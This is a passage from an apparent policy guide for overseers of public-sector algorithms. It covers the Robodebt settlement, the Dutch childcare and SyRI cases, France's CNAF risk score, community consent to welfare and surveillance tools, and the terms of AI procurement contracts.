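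The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class tried to appeal against the first settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more. The agreement, which Beach approved on 23 June 2026, provides up to $475 million for compensation, $60 million for administration and $13.5 million for legal costs. People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed $1,750. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can take $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with a cap of $50,000 for psychiatric illness. For the first time, people made ill by the death of someone close to them can also claim, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

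The court expects the fixed payments to finish by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Parliament passed a bill in September 2026 to exempt the payments from income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Beach awarded $35 million of the compensation to the company that had funded the appeal, and the company is still disputing its payout in the appeals court (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

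### What went wrong in the Netherlands

The Dutch state paid parents an advance towards their childcare costs. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to score applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The European AI & Society Fund's *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe*, drawing on an Amnesty International investigation, describes a system that classified anyone who was not a Dutch national as higher risk. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that officials had used nationality when picking groups of parents for fraud investigations.

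The model influenced whom officials checked, but a separate rule determined how much parents had to repay if they failed a check. The tax authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs had no right to any benefit for that year. Take a hypothetical family with €14,000 of childcare costs and a €12,000 advance. The parents should pay €2,000, but they have receipts for only €1,500. The missing €500 is 3.6% of the total costs, so a proportional rule would reduce the benefit by 3.6%, or about €430. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family would have to repay the full €12,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019. Officials also refused payment plans to many parents whom they had labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

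We can judge how much each part contributed by changing one at a time. With a perfectly accurate model and the same recovery rule, officials would have found more parents with small gaps in their paperwork and financially ruined more of them. With the same model and a proportional rule, foreign parents would still have faced more checks because of their nationality, which is discrimination, but a missing receipt would have cost them a few hundred euros. Without any model, the fraud teams would still have had their own lists of suspects. The recovery rule therefore explains most of the financial ruin, and the use of nationality helps explain who suffered it.

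The case for blaming policy is therefore stronger for Robodebt, which made no predictions, than for the Dutch scandal. Automation still mattered in both. Officials working out each Robodebt claim by hand would have raised far fewer debts, and might have noticed that the calculations made no sense.

### Why the counts of victims differ

The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to "more than 500,000 victims". Some other figures are higher and some are lower, mostly because they count different people.

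| Figure | Whom it counts |
|---|---|
| 648,000 | Everyone in the Australian class action in 2021 (The New Daily) |
| About 433,000 | People against whom the government asserted unlawful debts (Beach) |
| About 381,000 | Those from whom it recovered money (Beach) |
| About 116,000 | Those who had registered for the new settlement by March 2026 (Beach) |

The class was larger than the number of unlawful debts because it included people who got a letter and then supplied their real income, so the department never used averaging to calculate their debts. These people receive nothing under the new settlement, and some of them objected.

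The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents in the Netherlands were wrongly accused over six years. More than 60,000 people have since applied for compensation, and the state has not accepted all of them as victims. Other counts also include partners and children. An overseer who quotes any of these numbers should say whether it covers people who were contacted, charged, made to pay or compensated.

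### SyRI and the test of necessity

SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was authorized by statute. Since 2014 the law had let municipalities, the tax authority and other bodies combine up to 17 categories of data, including debts, fines, housing and education. A risk model then marked people as worth investigating. Civil society groups sued, and in 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped the system under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

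A state may interfere with private life only if it meets three conditions. The interference must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee how it will affect them. It must have a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime or protecting the country's economic well-being. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", and most of the argument is about this condition. To be necessary, the interference must meet a pressing social need, be proportionate to its benefit, and achieve something the state could not achieve by less intrusive means.

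The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate and important aim. The state lost on proportionality, largely because it would not disclose the risk model or the indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them. The court therefore could not check whether SyRI used more data than it needed, or whether it discriminated. Discrimination was a real danger, since the authorities had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. People received no notice that the system had processed their data, and no independent body reviewed each project in advance. The court held that a state that adopts new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance, and that this law failed to do so.

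The judgment does not establish that SyRI predicted badly, because nobody outside the government could tell whether it did. The judgment also came from a first-level court, and the state chose not to appeal, so higher Dutch courts never reviewed its reasoning.

### The French case

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, is defending its risk score before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the agency calculates more than 13 million scores a month from data on more than 32 million people. A low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise the score. Fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net, filed the case in October 2024, and ten more have since joined. They say that France's human rights ombudsman confirmed the discrimination in an opinion sent to the court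 in October 2025.

The first claim in the application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, is that the agency processes a disproportionate amount of data. The next claims concern automated decision-making and discrimination, and the claim that the score has no legal basis is only a fallback. A filing published by ANAS, the social workers' association, contains the further claim that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination.

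CNAF points to its results, reporting 29.2 million checks in 2025 and €508.8 million of detected fraud, up from €449.2 million the year before. But these totals do not show how much the score contributed, or how much fraud inspectors would have found by choosing people at random. A CNAF working group on ethics discussed random selection in November 2025. According to its notes, the agency would find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks, and anyone who keeps targeting must justify it very rigorously.

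In January 2026 the agency replaced the 2018 model and published the new model's code. The claimants then had to ask for the old code, because the decision they are challenging dates from when the old model was in use. In February, La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that the agency had not yet answered. The claimants had expected a hearing in the spring, but the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

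### Four questions before adoption

An overseer can turn these cases into four questions, and an agency should answer them in writing before it buys or builds anything.

*Which statute authorises the decision, and how does it require officials to reach it?* Both parts of the question matter equally. Australian law plainly allowed the recovery of overpayments, but it required officials to calculate them from actual fortnightly income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that officials attach any legal advice on that question to the copies that go to ministers. It also recommended a three-month limit for finalising draft advice or recording why it will not be finalised, since a draft is easy to ignore.

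*Does the law allow a machine to make or shape the decision?* European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and the SCHUFA ruling extends this to some scores that a human relies on heavily. US courts have more often asked whether people received due process. Even where automation is lawful, it gives officials no new powers. The income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done it by hand.

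*What problem does the system solve, and how large is the problem?* The Royal Commission wanted departments to document the assumptions and data behind any savings they expect from compliance measures. Amsterdam's advisory council of benefit recipients called the city's scoring plan "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

*What simpler remedy exists?* Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who advised the Dutch human rights institute, suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that an agency might do better to prevent fraud, given what it costs to build and run a fraud model properly. She also points out that fairness statistics can show a difference between groups but not whether there is a good reason for it. France has begun using employers' data to fill in claimants' income on benefit forms, which prevents many errors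 that an agency using a risk score would only look for afterwards.

### A model that drafts refusals

Suppose a benefits office wants a general-purpose model to draft its refusal letters. The statute lets claimants prove a disability with any relevant evidence. A manager, tired of incomplete files, adds a line to the model's instructions: "If there is no specialist's report from the last six months, draft a refusal for insufficient evidence." Claimants will now face a six-month rule that the legislature never enacted.

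Officials have always been able to do this on paper. In December 2024 CNAF issued a circular under which parents who lost their jobs could also lose a supplement to their disabled child's allowance, because they were receiving unemployment benefit. A parents' association asked the Conseil d'État to have the circular repealed, and Aubry reports in *Compléments d'AEEH* that the court agreed on 9 November 2026. The parents could fight the circular because they knew it existed, but a line in a model's instructions is much harder to find.

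The model may also apply a policy that nobody wrote down. If its instructions do not explain how to handle an annual income statement, it might average the income over 12 months or 26 fortnights, which seems reasonable at first glance, and put the result in a fluent letter.

| Question | What to ask about the refusal drafter |
|---|---|
| Which statute? | Can a lawyer match every ground for refusal in the instructions to a section of the law? |
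| May a machine shape it? | Does the caseworker decide before seeing the draft, or after? |
| What problem? | Are claims late because letters take too long to write, or because medical reports do? |
| What simpler remedy? | Would a set of standard letters do the job? |

The second question in the table is the most important, because a caseworker who receives the draft before deciding has to disagree with a finished refusal letter in order to grant the claim. If the caseworker has already refused the claim and recorded why, the model is only helping with the wording. The office should treat any instruction that could change an outcome as policy, with a lawyer's approval and a dated copy on file. Changes to tone or layout don't need a lawyer's approval.

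### The cost of waiting

Officials who want to move faster have a serious argument, which is that delay also harms people. Suppose 5,000 people are waiting for a decision and the office will eventually approve 60% of them. Each week of delay leaves 3,000 people without money they are entitled to. Legal reviewers tend to count the harm a new system might do and ignore the harm the current queue is already doing, but a fair test of necessity has to include both.

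Courts also treat lack of access as a wrong in itself. In May 2026 the Conseil d'État's *Services publics* (2026) announced an order requiring the French state to guarantee normal access to its online service for foreign residents, because users of a public service must be able to complete their applications. But the ruling only partly supports acting quickly, since the obstacle was a digital service that the state itself had introduced.

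The argument is weaker against the legal check than against longer reviews. The lawyers who warned about averaging needed at most two months, and ignoring them led to years of litigation for the government. The argument is also weaker for refusals and debts than for approvals. An office could reasonably let a model help with straightforward approvals while lawyers are still examining how it would handle refusals. Even that carries some risk, because a wrong approval can lead to an overpayment that the office may later demand back.

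### What carries over

Before an agency buys any technology, overseers should ask for the statute it relies on, the legal advice it received and the question it asked its lawyers. A harsh rule for recovering money is as dangerous when the agency uses a chatbot as when it uses a risk score.

Legal review needs to cover more, and happen more often, when an agency adopts a general-purpose model. For a scoring tool, lawyers could review the data, the model and the action that follows a high score, and repeat the review when a new version came out. With a general-purpose model, they also have to read the instructions staff give it, and read them again whenever someone changes them in a way that could affect an outcome.

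An agency that buys a general-purpose model has to justify each high-stakes task separately, because one finding of necessity cannot cover the whole system. The Hague court could weigh SyRI's intrusion against its one purpose of finding fraud and misuse, but a general-purpose model can serve many purposes. A good reason for using the model to translate letters does not justify using it to draft refusals.

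## Asking the people who will be judged

The people an agency plans to screen may think the system is a bad idea even if it is legal and addresses a real problem. Whether their opinion can change anything depends on how the agency asks for it. Officials use the phrase "community engagement" for everything from a web page to a binding vote, so an overseer should find out how much power people had over the decision.

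### Four levels of influence

| Level | What the agency does | What happens if people say no |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Tells people about the system | Nothing, because nobody asked them |
| Consulting | Asks for views, then decides alone | The agency can go ahead |
| Sharing design decisions | Needs people's agreement on some choices, such as which data to use | Those choices change, but the system goes ahead |
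| Power to refuse | Needs people's agreement before it starts | The system stops, at least until someone with authority publicly overrules them |

The last column is the quickest way to tell the levels apart. Community consent means that the people the system will judge have agreed to it, or at least had a real chance to refuse, so only a level that gives them the power to refuse qualifies.

APHSA, an association of American human services agencies, has asked the federal government for practical examples of how agencies can "inform, consult, involve, collaborate, and empower the public". It also wants agencies to explain why they reject particular recommendations. This requirement would make it harder for agencies to collect advice and then ignore it, although they would still make the decisions.

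*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites a survey of more than 80 papers on participation in AI, which found that most projects asked communities for information but gave them no real control.

### Amsterdam asks its welfare recipients

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model for picking out welfare applications that needed investigation. While building it, the city consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. The council could advise on welfare policy whether or not the city asked.

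City staff first presented the plan in the autumn of 2021. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform, they explained the model's purpose, its data, the bias analysis and how the model would change caseworkers' jobs, then answered questions. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Anke van der Vliet, a council member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, told reporters in an account published by the Pulitzer Center.

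Two more meetings followed, and in response to the council's concerns the developers reduced the number of variables and removed age, which members considered discriminatory. But in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the experiment and took no further part in it. Its members still objected to possible bias. They also thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and that it was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control.

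The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project, and the city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters he thought the whole council was never going to support Smart Check. He thought the group had "too much emotion" about the benefit system and that members feared another scandal. He may be right, but he joined the team only after the council had given its advice, so he did not see the consultation himself. If officials could predict that recipients would refuse, they had a good reason to take the question to elected politicians.

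Elected councillors learned of the project in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council gave its advice and the same month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that they were "being informed" and had no vote. The public could read about the project in the government's Algorithm Register. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model's expected advantages and the city's impact assessments but does not mention that the recipients' own council had advised against it.

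In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the pilot could not rule out discrimination. Councillors asked for a technical briefing, held in March 2024, and accepted the alderman's decision on 17 April.

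Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role. That is true of the choice of variables, but the alderman stopped because of the pilot's results. With better results, the city would probably have kept the model over the council's objection. On the scale above, Amsterdam consulted people and took some of their advice on design, but never gave them the power to refuse.

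By carrying on, the city discovered that its caseworkers had biases of their own, which it could cite as a benefit of the project. Van der Vliet responded that the council had always said caseworkers were biased. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague asking whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

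### The council's abolition

Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024. The city government said an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly, and its explanation does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city executive had proposed the abolition on 12 December 2023, a few weeks after the alderman stopped Smart Check, but timing alone is weak evidence that the dispute caused it.

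For the next year the city consulted organisations that represented recipients, with no ordinance setting out their rights. It then created a new advisory board under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The city executive appoints the board's six to twelve members, who have six weeks to answer a request for advice and can extend the deadline once by up to four weeks. The executive must give them timely information and explicitly consider any advice that arrives on time, but it can ignore late advice.

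Former members of the Participation Council cannot join the new board. The city describes this as a term limit, and it does bring in new people, but it also excludes the recipients who had learned to question a risk model. City staff write up the board's advice as the board wishes, which saves the unpaid members a lot of work but makes them depend on the organisation they are criticising. The city still only consults the board, and the consultation now has a deadline.

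### What families and caseworkers said

Child-welfare agencies use predictive models to help decide which families to investigate. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes seven online workshops with 35 people who had experience of the child-welfare system. Fourteen were parents who described themselves as affected by it, and 20 had worked for an agency or studied child social work, with some overlap. In each workshop, participants spent ten minutes learning how the models work, then an hour in discussion and 20 minutes proposing changes.

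Of the 32 people who answered a survey question, 19 disagreed that current models would improve outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. One parent said that families already fighting the agency would also "have to fight this computer system". Caseworkers worried that managers would blame them if they disagreed with a score and a child was later hurt. A few participants thought that models with the right data could reduce individual bias while larger reforms were under way.

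We can't infer from these figures what families in general think. The researchers recruited 13 people through an organisation for affected parents, which also trains advocates, and found most of the others through contacts who passed on an invitation. The group included only one former foster youth and nobody under 18.

The more useful lesson is that agencies will not hear about alternatives to a model if they ask only which variables to include. In an earlier study, Brown and colleagues (2019) worked with an agency that was developing a model and asked participants about particular design choices. Participants in both studies distrusted the system, but Stapleton and colleagues also asked whether agencies should use such models at all. Their participants proposed using the data to evaluate agencies and caseworkers, advising teachers when a report to the authorities was unnecessary, and giving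 money directly to families.

Asking caseworkers is no substitute for asking families. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) draws on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. But the study found no evidence that they opposed the tools on principle. An agency that consulted only such caseworkers could easily conclude that nobody objected to the tools.

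Pandey and Saxena found a similar gap in the official record of Allegheny County's screening tool. The county reported six project-specific meetings to gather community input. The outside participants named in the documents were professionals and organisations, including service providers, foundations, advocacy groups and a family court judge. Families appeared only as the people whose data the tool used. Parents may have attended the meetings, but the documents show that the county kept no record of what affected parents wanted.

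### The dispute in New York City

New York's Administration for Children's Services has used predictive scores since 2018. *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (Defector, 2026) reports that the agency now has six algorithms. The first uses 279 variables and draws on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child was severely harmed. The variables include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood and whether a parent was abused as a child. Earlier contact with the agency also counts, even if investigators found no abuse or neglect.

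Critics say the scores penalise families for being poor or Black. The agency's technical audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency attributes partly to real differences between the groups. It says the algorithms need no public oversight because they only rank cases for employees to review, and people make the final decisions.

The agency's argument would exempt almost every tool in this field from public discussion, since most of them rank cases for someone to review. Deciding which families get extra attention is a serious use of power. That attention might also save a child's life, and families and the public could weigh that benefit if the city asked them. City law requires a yearly disclosure of AI tools, but this informs people without consulting them, and according to Defector the entries do not explain in detail what data the agency used or how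 caseworkers use the results.

Defector is openly hostile to the agency. Its evidence about secrecy and the choice of variables is strong, but it does not show that children or families would be better off if caseworkers had no scores.

In St. Paul, Minnesota, by contrast, parents and teachers blocked an algorithm meant to predict which children would end up in the juvenile justice system. Stapleton and colleagues attribute this to organised opposition. A community can sometimes refuse a tool without formal power to do so, but only if it finds out in time and has people able to run a campaign.

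### Public votes on police technology

Some American cities have laws that let them refuse police surveillance technology. By 2021, 25 jurisdictions had passed some version of an ordinance known as Community Control Over Police Surveillance. Elected councillors normally vote in public before the police acquire the technology; residents do not vote themselves, despite the ordinance's name.

Oakland, California, has one of the strongest versions, and it works in three steps:

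1. The police bring the proposed technology to the Privacy Advisory Commission, a body of nine civilian volunteers.
2. The commission makes a recommendation to the city council.
3. The council considers the recommendation and may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and rights are safe.

In terms of the scale, the commission is consulted and the elected council holds the power to refuse.

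Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or council approval. Opponents spoke at several hearings, but the council voted for the technology in September 2020. Until the council passed an ordinance in 2021, the city did not require a public hearing and a vote before police deployed new surveillance technology.

The ordinance lets the police go ahead without approval in "exigent circumstances", which the police themselves define, and the council considers approval in closed session. Tawana Petty, who had campaigned against facial recognition in the city for years, warned that repeated extensions could negate the policy. A safer ordinance would define an emergency, end the exception after a fixed number of days and require the police to report each use publicly.

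In Oakland, the problem was getting officials to comply. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had broken the ordinance by failing to provide documents the commission had requested. The commission's members were volunteers, with no full-time staff to follow up on its requests.

There is better evidence that these ordinances changed procedure than that they changed policing. In Oakland, the council must now decide before a purchase, and residents can sue under the law. Pandey and Saxena do not show that the police bought less technology or treated residents better as a result. They argue that official record-keeping filters out the objections that would most limit an agency's power, and they treat even Oakland's partial success as the same problem moving elsewhere. A theory that flexible is hard to disprove, but overseers can still use it to check whether a consultation report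 has anywhere to record "do not build this".

Voters can also weaken such laws. In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy on it to the city's elected supervisors.

### Who speaks for a community?

The San Francisco vote suggests that communities do not always want more control over their police. People disagree, and the people a tool will affect most may be a small minority of voters. Many Detroiters belong to both of the groups invoked in that city's debate. Petty spoke at the hearing about Black residents under surveillance, and Councillor James Tate justified his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

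Experts can't settle this either. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, which advises the city on algorithms, consists of academic specialists. They can find errors that welfare recipients would miss, but most have probably never had an inspector come to their home. In child welfare, the children the tool is meant to protect are often too young to take part, and their interests may conflict with their parents'.

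No selection method fully solves the problem. An agency could draw some members by lot from its own case files, including people it investigated and cleared, and pay them. It should also include organisations, whose staff can follow a project for years and have less to fear from the agency than a claimant does. Amsterdam's new board aims for an equal split between recipients and organisations, with at most one seat per organisation.

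### Can people refuse their own investigation?

The Participation Council asked Amsterdam to stop using one method of checking applications, and caseworkers would have gone on checking them. The request therefore avoided the problem officials often raise when they object to community consent, that a tax office cannot let tax evaders decide whether it audits them. Officials are right that nobody should have a veto over enforcement itself.

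Most people a fraud tool screens have done nothing wrong, and any false positives would harm them. They have as much right as taxpayers to a say in the screening method.

A permanent veto would still go too far. A small panel could use it to protect a worse existing process, and other people also have an interest in the result. A reasonable compromise is to let the panel's refusal stop the system until an elected body votes in public to overrule it and gives written reasons. Under that rule, Amsterdam's elected councillors would have considered Smart Check in the spring of 2022, a year before they heard of it. They might have approved the system, but they would have had to defend their decision.

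### When refusing costs money

Individual consent means little when a person needs the benefit. Suppose a benefit form has a box that claimants can tick to let the office process their claim with AI. Claims take three weeks if the box is ticked and ten if it isn't. A claimant with no savings will tick it, and the office will then report that nearly everyone agreed to the use of AI.

People are free to refuse only if the office still handles their claim by the same deadline and under the same rules, and doesn't hold the refusal against them. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) went some way towards this by requiring US federal agencies to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable, and to make the option prominent and accessible. An agency could waive the requirement if the human alternative would be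 less fair, or if opting out would cause the agency undue hardship.

The rule did not require agencies to let people opt out of AI used solely to detect fraud, which is sensible because anyone planning fraud would opt out. A group therefore has to give or refuse consent to fraud tools on everyone's behalf. The rule that replaced this one in 2025 has no general right to opt out and offers a choice only to people in pilots, and only "when possible".

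### One purchase, many uses

The consultations in Amsterdam and Allegheny each concerned a tool with a single purpose, so officials could identify the people it would be used to judge and, at least in principle, invite them. When an agency buys a general-purpose model, it has no such group to invite.

Suppose a county buys chatbot licences for 8,000 employees in January, mainly for emails and reports. It doesn't consult families because nobody plans to use the model on them. In May, a child-welfare team starts using it to summarise families' histories for the staff who answer the abuse hotline. A law that requires a hearing before a purchase does not apply, because the county has bought nothing new. The team may see the summaries as a way to save time rather than as a new system. The tool could now influence which families get investigated, and they have had no say in its use, even though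 no official decided against consulting them.

Many large federal agencies have already handed out chatbots on at least this scale, so this order of events is realistic. Sharing tools between agencies causes a similar problem. Vought tells federal agencies to share the custom-built AI code and models they use, with some exceptions. One agency could discuss a model with its own claimants, and a second agency could then adopt it and apply it to people who have never heard of it.

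### The federal duty to ask

US federal rules set duties according to how agencies use AI, which is the right starting point for general-purpose models. But the duty to ask the people who will be judged has weakened.

| | 2024 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Affected communities | Agencies must consult them, including underserved communities | No separate duty to consult them |
| The public | Agencies must seek feedback "where appropriate" | Agencies must provide an option to submit feedback "where appropriate" |
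| Use of feedback | Must inform decisions; the agency should not use the AI if it concludes that it would do more harm than good | Must inform decisions |
| Suggested methods | Include hearings, surveys and contact with employee groups and unions | Include hearings and surveys |

The Trump administration's rule keeps the phrase "where appropriate" from the 2024 rule, but it no longer requires agencies to seek out the people their systems would affect. An agency can instead put a comment form on a website and wait for responses. People who are ill, short of time or afraid of losing their benefits are the least likely to fill it in.

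Even the older rule only required agencies to consult, since each agency judged for itself whether a system did more harm than good. Agencies did not have to consult the target of a fraud investigation, but the rule suggested that consulting a representative group might be appropriate instead. That provision reasonably addresses the worry about tipping off fraudsters, and it could easily be restored to the current rule.

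Nobody can say how well the 2024 rule would have worked, because the White House replaced it on 3 April 2025, four months after the 1 December 2024 deadline for agencies to comply.

### Asking about each use

A better approach would be to seek consent for each use of a model. The agency would start from its list of high-stakes tasks and ask the people affected before staff begin a new one. The amount of power it gives them would depend on what the model does:

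| Proposed use | Minimum level |
|---|---|
| Drafting notices about opening hours | Informing |
| Translating claimants' letters | Consulting, with the option of a human translator |
| Summarising claim files | Sharing design decisions, such as what every summary must include |
| Ranking people for fraud checks or child-welfare investigations | Power to refuse, unless an elected body overrules it |

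Claimants don't need to understand how a model works to judge how an agency uses it. In workshops run by Stapleton and colleagues, only two participants had significant technical knowledge of predictive models, yet the group produced detailed criticism after a ten-minute introduction. An agency using a general-purpose model can make the discussion even more concrete by showing a panel an invented claim file next to the model's summary and asking what is missing. People who have made such a claim may notice at once that the summary leaves out the claimant's bad days, or the carer who does the cooking.

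If an office had 12 high-stakes uses and gave a panel six weeks to review each in turn, the reviews would take 72 weeks. Grouping similar uses into four sets would cut that to 24. If the panel had 12 members and met for three half-day sessions on each set, paying each member $150 per session would cost $21,600 in total. The office would also have to pay for staff, translation and childcare. A large agency could afford this, but a small town would find it hard and might need to share a panel with its neighbours.

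Delay also harms claimants when a use is good. An office that needs urgent translation for newly arrived refugees should not wait six weeks, so it needs an emergency exception, with limits that Detroit's exception lacks. Agencies will also be tempted to describe a new use as a small change to an old one. A workable rule is that an agency returns to the panel when a change could alter the outcome of a case or extend the use to a new group of people.

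Panel members may also get tired of being asked, especially if nothing changes. After years of campaigning in Detroit, Petty said she was "beyond exhausted". An agency should therefore ask only about uses it is still prepared to drop, and answer each objection in writing.

### What carries over

Before committing to a system, agencies should ask the people who will be judged whether to use it, as well as how to design it. They should publish any advice to stop, along with their reply. An overseer can check all of this in the same way for a chatbot as for a risk score.

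A hearing held before an agency buys a general-purpose model will come too early to identify the people affected. The agency needs a standing panel to consult whenever staff propose a new high-stakes use. Different uses will need different members, since disability claimants cannot speak for families under investigation.

Oakland's councillors can vote on a particular surveillance tool and know roughly what they are approving. But if a single vote approved a general-purpose model such as Claude or Gemini for a whole county, officials would still know almost nothing about whether families accept its use on their files.

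## Writing the contract

When an agency buys a model from a company, most of what an overseer can later demand depends on the contract. If the agency did not negotiate the right to test the model or keep its records, the supplier can refuse or charge extra.

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes two small purchases in which contract terms limited what FEMA, the US disaster agency, could do. FEMA bought a tool that assesses storm damage from aerial images, then found that it could not share the results with state partners because it had not obtained the rights. To meet a deadline, it used an existing contract to buy a second tool, which helped communities write disaster plans. That contract did not let FEMA require the supplier to test the product after the award. FEMA has since retired both tools.

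An overseer should read five parts of any AI contract before the agency signs it:

| Part of the contract | What depends on it later |
|---|---|
| Data rights | Whether the agency can keep and share what goes into the model and what comes out, and whether the supplier can train on it |
| Test access | Whether the agency, or a researcher it chooses, can run its own cases and publish the results |
| Audit rights | Whether an auditor can see logs, incident records and the supplier's own test reports |
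| Trade-secret terms | What the supplier can keep from the agency, and what the agency must keep from everyone else |
| Exit terms | Whether the agency can leave without losing its records or interrupting payments |

Suppliers also cite trade secrecy to withhold information from defendants in court and from people who request public records. But often the agency doesn't have the information either. In an earlier study cited in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), Brauneis and Goodman examined records requests to 42 US agencies. They found that the agencies consistently lacked basic facts about their systems, such as what data the developer had used to train them.

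### How tools get in without review

In a full tender, a city invites proposals and compares them before signing a contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), a study based on interviews with employees of seven cities, found six common steps in this process and two ways to skip several of them. An employee can use a purchasing card to buy anything below a cost threshold, and a city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. Five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves, so buying was their main opportunity to control what they used.

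Both shortcuts exist for good reasons, since nobody wants a six-month tender for a $300 subscription. But the threshold is based on the tool's price, which has little to do with how much harm the tool could do. Suppose a caseworker uses a $25-a-month chatbot to summarise 30 claim files a week. Over a 50-week year, the city spends $300 and the model summarises 1,500 people's claims.

An employee can start a free trial without even using a purchasing card. They accept the supplier's standard terms with a click, and the finance office has no payment to notice. By the time the trial ends, staff who like the tool will be asking the agency to keep it.

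Suppliers also add AI to software that an agency already has. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US government's buying, acquired a program for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot it had not asked for. GAO calls this vendor-driven buying. Agencies get new features sooner, but if the contract has no terms about AI, they risk unexpected costs and a model that becomes less reliable over time. An unrequested chatbot that answers maintenance questions is fairly harmless, but a similar addition to case-management software could put AI summaries in front of every caseworker after a single update.

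Agencies can close most of these gaps by requiring staff to list each new task before they try it on a real case, regardless of what the tool costs or how the agency got it. Their IT departments can also switch off new AI features until someone approves them. A very short form for low-stakes tools would keep the delay small.

### What suppliers say about their own products

Many American cities and counties ask suppliers to describe their AI systems on a standard form, the AI FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, created it. The form has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as the system's purpose, training data and test results. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from government.

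Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, but only 16 of the 39 got full marks for that. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods", and another wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

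Twenty-one of the 39 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number for it. Some of the others gave a nearly useless number, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. None of the suppliers reported a test on a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products.

Officials used the forms in different ways. Some wanted evidence that a system was good enough to buy and were disappointed not to find it. One finance specialist didn't want technical detail and asked only how the product solved the problem. Others phoned the supplier to ask more when an answer was vague. Agencies also relied on general security certificates, which don't show whether a model treats claimants fairly.

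Suppliers wrote so little for several reasons. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable list, and several companies treated theirs as an advertisement. They also feared that competitors would use records requests to obtain anything a company told a government. Companies that build on someone else's model often could not say what was in the training data, because OpenAI or another developer had never told them.

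The researchers took part in the coalition's meetings while studying it, and 39 forms is a small sample. But suppliers that volunteer for a transparency scheme are probably more open than most, so the typical supplier may disclose even less. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation and judging quality through pilots, testing and independent audits. They suspect mandatory forms with open-ended questions would have similar problems, but they did not study any.

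An agency can make the same form more useful by attaching it to the contract. If the supplier has to warrant that its answers are true, the agency can enforce a claim like "90% accuracy", so the supplier will want to define what that means before signing.

### Thirteen federal purchases

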